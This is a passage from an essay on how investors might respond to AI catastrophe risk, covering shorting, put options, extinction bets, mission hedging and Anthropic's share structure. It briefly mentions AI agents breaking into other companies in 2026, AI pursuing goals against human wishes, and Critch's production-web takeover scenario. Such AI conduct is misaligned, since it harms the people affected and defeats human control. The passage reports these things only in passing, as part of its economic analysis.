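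There are also reasons to doubt that investors receive this reward. Before the adjustments, the gap in returns between the most and least sensitive shares was 0.43% a month, which could easily be due to chance. Shen calculated the adjusted gap in 75 ways, and it was statistically significant in only 24 of them. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups also fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. If investors can't tell which shares will carry the risk next month, they can hardly demand a reward for it.

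Shen did not test whether investors price a loss of control over AI. The MIT catalogue lists AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", but none of the 14 topics matched that category closely enough to receive any weight. The newspaper did cover the subject, and Shen quotes a headline about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but such articles were apparently too few or too varied to form their own topic. The sample also ends in December 2025, before AI agents broke into other companies and Anthropic published its prospectus.

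A longer sample might contain enough articles about loss of control to measure coverage of it. Shen's method could then show whether investors demand higher returns from companies that would suffer after a serious accident, for example because governments banned their products. The method would still be poorly suited to studying extinction risk, because it compares shares with different exposures to the same risk, and extinction would leave every shareholder with the same return.

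## How should an investor who fears catastrophe invest?

Share prices and interest rates may hardly reflect the danger of extinction, so people who think the danger is large could try to profit from the difference. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks they should bet that shares will fall. Few of them do, and many own AI shares instead. Cowen finds this inconsistent, but whether he is right depends largely on how prices would move in the last years before a catastrophe.

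### Cowen's challenge

In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen challenges effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of them worry about AI, and he asks whether they have considered being *short* the market, which means holding a position that gains when prices fall. He lists ten common replies, including "Why should I have to gamble?", "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" He calls the replies "first-order wrong" because people use them to dismiss the question without much thought.

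Cowen answers only the first, saying that for a pessimist the bet would be a hedge, not a gamble. He leaves the rest as an exercise, but some of the flaws are easy to find. People buy fire insurance without knowing when their house will burn down. Money would still be useful if the catastrophe came slowly or many people survived it. Another reply is that the pessimists have already made a lot of money from Nvidia shares, but those gains show only that AI is important, not that it is deadly. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen calls such purchases "easy bets" because someone completely wrong about the danger still earns a normal return.

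He also suspects that people who won't pay for protection know "deep down" that AI won't be so bad. This follows only if the protection would be worth buying for someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe.

### Right in the end and bankrupt first

The most direct way to bet against a company is to *sell short*, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose an investor with $100,000 borrows 1,000 shares in an AI company and sells them at $100 each. Her account now holds $200,000, but she owes 1,000 shares. Her broker requires her to have enough in the account to buy the shares back and still have at least 30% of their cost left over. If she has less than that, the broker demands more money, which is known as a *margin call*, and buys the shares back at her expense if she can't pay. The table ignores interest and fees.

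| When | Share price | Cost of buying back the shares | What she would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After a year | $130 | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| One day in the second year | $153 | $153,000 | $47,000 |
| The next day | $200.43 | $200,430 | −$430 |
| After an AI accident in the third year | $20 | $20,000 | $180,000, if she had still held the position |

The investor was right that the shares would crash, but before they did, they rose 31% in a single day, and she lost the last of her money and owed her broker $430. If she had shorted only 200 shares, she could have met the broker's requirement until the price passed about $460, but she would have made only $16,000 from the crash.

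Short selling suits AI pessimists particularly badly, because many of their own scenarios begin with years of rising profits. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* points out that a short seller has to be right about the course of events as well as the outcome. If the outcome is extinction, she can't spend her winnings even if she stays solvent until then.

### Insurance that has to pay before the end

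Cowen would avoid margin calls by buying *put options*. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It becomes valuable if the share price falls far enough, and the owner can't lose more than the put cost. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall, and keeping the rest of your money in ordinary investments.

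If $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in a crash, the buyer profits on average when the chance of a crash is above 5% a year. She might reasonably buy them at a somewhat lower chance, as people do with house insurance, because the money would arrive when she needed it most. But the puts help her only in a crash after which she can still use the money. If she also thinks there is a 3% yearly chance of extinction without warning, the puts are no more valuable to her.

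The journalist Tom Chivers made a similar objection. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, but then the bet would be pointless. In reply, Marginal Revolution argues that most of the bad scenarios include earlier moments of "great worry and catastrophe", when owners of put options could sell them at a profit.

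An accident that killed thousands of people would probably cause a market crash. But in Critch's production web, business booms until late in the story, and a sudden jump in capability may leave no time for a panic. The accidents of 2026 might have caused one, but Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November.

Strange Loop Canon has a better argument for Cowen's side. If enough people came to fear AI, prices would fall, so a pessimist who refuses to bet must believe that nobody else will be persuaded in time. That is an awkward belief for pessimists who spend their lives trying to persuade people. But if they succeeded, governments might restrict AI, which would lower AI companies' profits and also make a catastrophe less likely. The puts would then pay out when pessimists had less need of compensation. Strange Loop Canon concedes that someone who expects the end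 to come without warning has nothing to bet on in the markets.

### Why more danger need not mean fewer shares

*The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, reaches the opposite conclusion to Cowen's. Being *long* means owning an investment and gaining when its price rises. According to the extract in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), the post models an investor who can buy a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky share in another industry. Fear of death makes future money less valuable to her, but it reduces the value of all three investments equally, so it doesn't change the best mix.

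For example, an investor might give AI shares a 60% chance of tripling and a 30% chance of halving, and humanity a 10% chance of extinction. If she becomes more pessimistic, she might change these figures to 40%, 20% and 40%. In both cases, tripling is twice as likely as halving if she survives, and if she doesn't, it doesn't matter what she owned.

With one risky share and a safe bond, the standard formula for the fraction of her wealth to put in the share is

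(μ − r)/(ησ²)

Here μ is the share's expected yearly return, r is the return on the bond, σ is the standard deviation of the share's return and η measures how much she dislikes risk. If μ is 7%, r is 2%, σ is 20% and η is 2, she should put 0.05/(2 × 0.04), or 62.5%, of her wealth in the share. The hazard rate does not appear in the formula.

But the formula assumes that the share's expected return and risk stay the same until the end. If prices are likely to crash before a catastrophe, as Cowen thinks, μ is lower. If μ is 2%, she should own no shares, and if it is lower still, she should sell short. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute, but it does show that an investor who believes the danger is large should bet against the market only if she also expects it to lower prices while she can still profit.

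In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. Some favour *call options* on index funds, which pay off if the market rises quickly. He argues that these people believe above all that AI will transform the world, and that for an investor the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias still finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view is hard to distinguish from optimism. This seems only mildly embarrassing if fear of extinction has little effect on which investments are best.

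### Spending sooner or borrowing

Danger should have more effect on how much people save. In the same kind of model, an investor with an η of 1 should spend a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her impatience plus the hazard rate. If her impatience is 1%, she should spend 1% of her wealth when there is no danger and 6% when the hazard rate is 5%, or about a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years. If η is 2 and the other figures are unchanged, the same danger raises her spending only from about 2.3% to 4.8%. Someone who thinks the hazard rate is 1% should make a much smaller change, and might save more if she also fears losing her job to AI.

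The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of extinction fanciful, thinks pessimists who believed what they said would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. But they would have to repay the loan if they were wrong. Someone who borrows $10,000 for ten years at 5% above inflation will owe about $16,300 in today's money. If she values a dollar equally whenever she spends it, she gains on average only if the chance of extinction in those ten years is above 39%. At 10% above inflation, which is closer to what people pay on personal loans, the chance has to be above 61%. Borrowing heavily therefore makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that extinction is near.

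### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky found a way to bet on extinction by having the optimist pay first. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans do not control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. If none are, Yudkowsky will at least have had the use of the $100.

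Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. For Yudkowsky, it was a loan that he would not have to repay if the world ended. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. He should therefore have accepted only if he thought the chance of the world ending by 2030 was above about 35%.

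We can't infer that this was Yudkowsky's estimate, partly because the sum was so small. He also gave another motive for the bet, perhaps as a joke. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to stop AI from destroying the world.

Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms for nine years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Caplan would then double his money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year. By the same calculation as before, the bet makes sense for Colburn only if he puts the chance of extinction above about 46%. People who put the danger at 10% or 20% would be right to refuse both bets, so the shortage of takers is not evidence that they are insincere.

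Such bets also stay small because the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay money that the pessimist had good reason to spend. A pessimist could avoid this problem by betting on an event that makes survival more likely, such as an international agreement to slow AI development. If that event occurred, she would collect her winnings and expect to live long enough to enjoy them.

### Buying what one fears

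Donors to AI safety have another possible reason to own AI shares. In a Federal Reserve paper, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced *mission hedging*, an investment strategy for charitable foundations. A foundation that fights climate change, for example, might buy shares in oil companies. If the world burned more oil than expected, the shares would probably rise, and the foundation would have more money when it had more work to do. Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes and thought it might work best for AI. A donor's AI shares would rise if AI advanced quickly, just when safety researchers might most need the money.

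In the next table, fast and slow progress are equally likely. A donor can put $1 million into AI shares or a diversified fund, which spreads its money across many kinds of investment.

| Investment | Value if AI advances fast | Value if AI advances slowly | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $2.0 million | $0.9 million | $1.45 million |
| Diversified fund | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

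If a dollar of safety work does three times as much good when AI advances fast, the AI shares do 15% more good on average than the fund, even though the shares earn less. If the dollar does only 10% more good, the fund is slightly better. If it does half as much good because fast progress leaves researchers so little time, the fund is clearly better.

Mission hedging therefore depends on three conditions. AI share prices have to rise with AI progress, which they might not if competition passed the gains to customers. Extra money has to be more useful when AI advances fast, which it might not be if governments and other donors were already rushing to fund the same work. And the donor has to sell the shares and spend the money before the outcome is settled, which would be impossible in a sudden takeoff.

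Michael Dickens tested the idea with numbers in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). He models donors who start with their money in one risky company, as founders often do, and works out where they should move their next dollar. In the main version, the value of a dollar of safety work rises in proportion to AI progress. He assumes that AI shares return 7% a year with a standard deviation of 25%, and that the alternative, a global mix of shares and bonds, returns 5% with a standard deviation of 9%.

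The mixture looks better than AI shares once the donor borrows to buy more of it. To reach a standard deviation of 30%, the risk Dickens thinks donors should aim for, they can invest 3.33 times their own money in the mixture. If borrowing costs 2%, as he assumes, their return is 3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2%, or 12%. Borrowing to reach the same risk with AI shares returns 8%. The hedge has to make up that difference by paying more when money does the most good.

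Whether AI shares can beat the worldwide mixture depends on how unevenly AI progresses and how closely the shares follow that progress. Dickens measures how closely they follow it by *correlation*, which is 0 if two things vary independently and 1 if they move together perfectly. The table shows the correlation that AI shares would need to beat the mixture.

| Standard deviation of yearly AI progress | Correlation needed |
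|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is high enough |

Dickens's estimates of the standard deviation ranged from about 4% to 20%. He had too little history to measure the correlation for AI companies, so he looked at other industries from 1973 to 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns. Shares in chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with AI's performance on standard tests, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500. He guessed that a carefully chosen hedge could reach 0.5 at most. On most of these figures, the hedge does worse than the worldwide mixture. Even on optimistic figures, it did worse than shares selected for traits that have historically brought higher returns.

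Dickens is about 70% confident that safety donors should not hedge this way. He admits he had no strong justification for his assumptions about the value of a dollar. In another version of the model, money grows until transformative AI arrives, so faster progress leaves less time for growth. Hedging did worse in that version for every reasonable set of figures he tried.

The conclusion also depends heavily on whether donors can borrow to invest. Many ordinary donors can't, and Dickens thinks they should probably hedge after all. His data are also old, as he wrote before ChatGPT, when AI was only a small part of Google's business and no leading AI laboratory had listed its shares. Anthropic's shares should follow AI progress more closely than an index of chip makers did, although they could fall if the progress came from OpenAI.

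### Does buying AI shares speed up AI?

Mission hedging would defeat its purpose if the donor's money made AI advance faster. A company receives money when it sells new shares, but not when investors later trade them with each other. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and the private sale alongside it. Some of the money investors paid in the flotation went to the seven founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million at the offer price, according to The Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*.

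Later trades can still help the company indirectly, because a higher share price lowers its *cost of capital*, the return it has to offer investors. Suppose that buying $1 million of Anthropic shares raises its valuation of $1.5 trillion by $1 million. If the company then sold $100 billion of new shares, it would receive about $67,000 more for them. The true effect is probably smaller, because investors who don't worry about AI would sell some of their shares as the price rose.

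A large boycott would have more effect. In the earlier tobacco example, investors who refused to buy lowered the share price from $62.50 to $50, so a company that wanted to raise $100 million would have to sell 2 million shares instead of 1.6 million. But investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available in Anthropic's flotation, so another buyer would have taken any worried investor's place. An early private investor can make more difference, because a young company has fewer other sources of money. Dickens cites Christiano, who thought that selling shares in harmful companies works somewhat well, and Jonathan Harris, who calculated that the effect is positive but negligible.

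### Votes and divided loyalties at Anthropic

Worried investors might accept a small effect on the cost of capital if owning shares let them vote for caution. At Anthropic they have almost no chance of winning such a vote. The company has five classes of shares and offered only Class A to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to The Financial Express, the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A company jointly owned by the founders holds a single share with the other 50.1%. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, quotes the prospectus's warning that public investors can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

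The founders also own Class A shares that give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven agreed, they would have about 61% of the vote. They could then outvote shareholders who wanted Anthropic to slow down, as well as those who wanted it to take more risks for profit.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the company's board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it chooses must weigh shareholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities as a result. Someone who wants Anthropic to be cautious should therefore care more about who the trustees are than about how many shares cautious people own.

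Owning shares in an AI company may affect an investor's judgment more than it affects the company. If a donor to AI safety holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares, a law that delayed new models and halved the share price would cost the donor $500 million. Charities the donor supports might think the law was needed but hesitate to campaign for it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because people easily find reasons to oppose a law that would cost them so much money.

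Giving the shares to charity removes only part of the conflict. A *donor-advised fund* is an account whose money must go to charity, usually on the donor's advice. The donor can't profit personally but may still want the shares to rise to have more to give away. The fund also might not control the votes on its shares. The Financial Express reports that Amodei has the irrevocable right to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to such funds.

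Safety researchers at AI companies have the same conflict if much of their pay is in shares. One contributor to *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI* has considered a fund that would buy these shares, so that the researchers could call for a halt or expose wrongdoing without ruining themselves financially. The fund's backers would then take on the conflict. If safety donors paid for it, even more of the money for safety research would depend on AI companies doing well.

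Much of the funding for AI safety may already depend on AI shares, since large donors such as Jaan Tallinn hold them and would all have less to give after a crash. A donor with no AI shares might therefore do more good by owning something that would keep its value in a crash.
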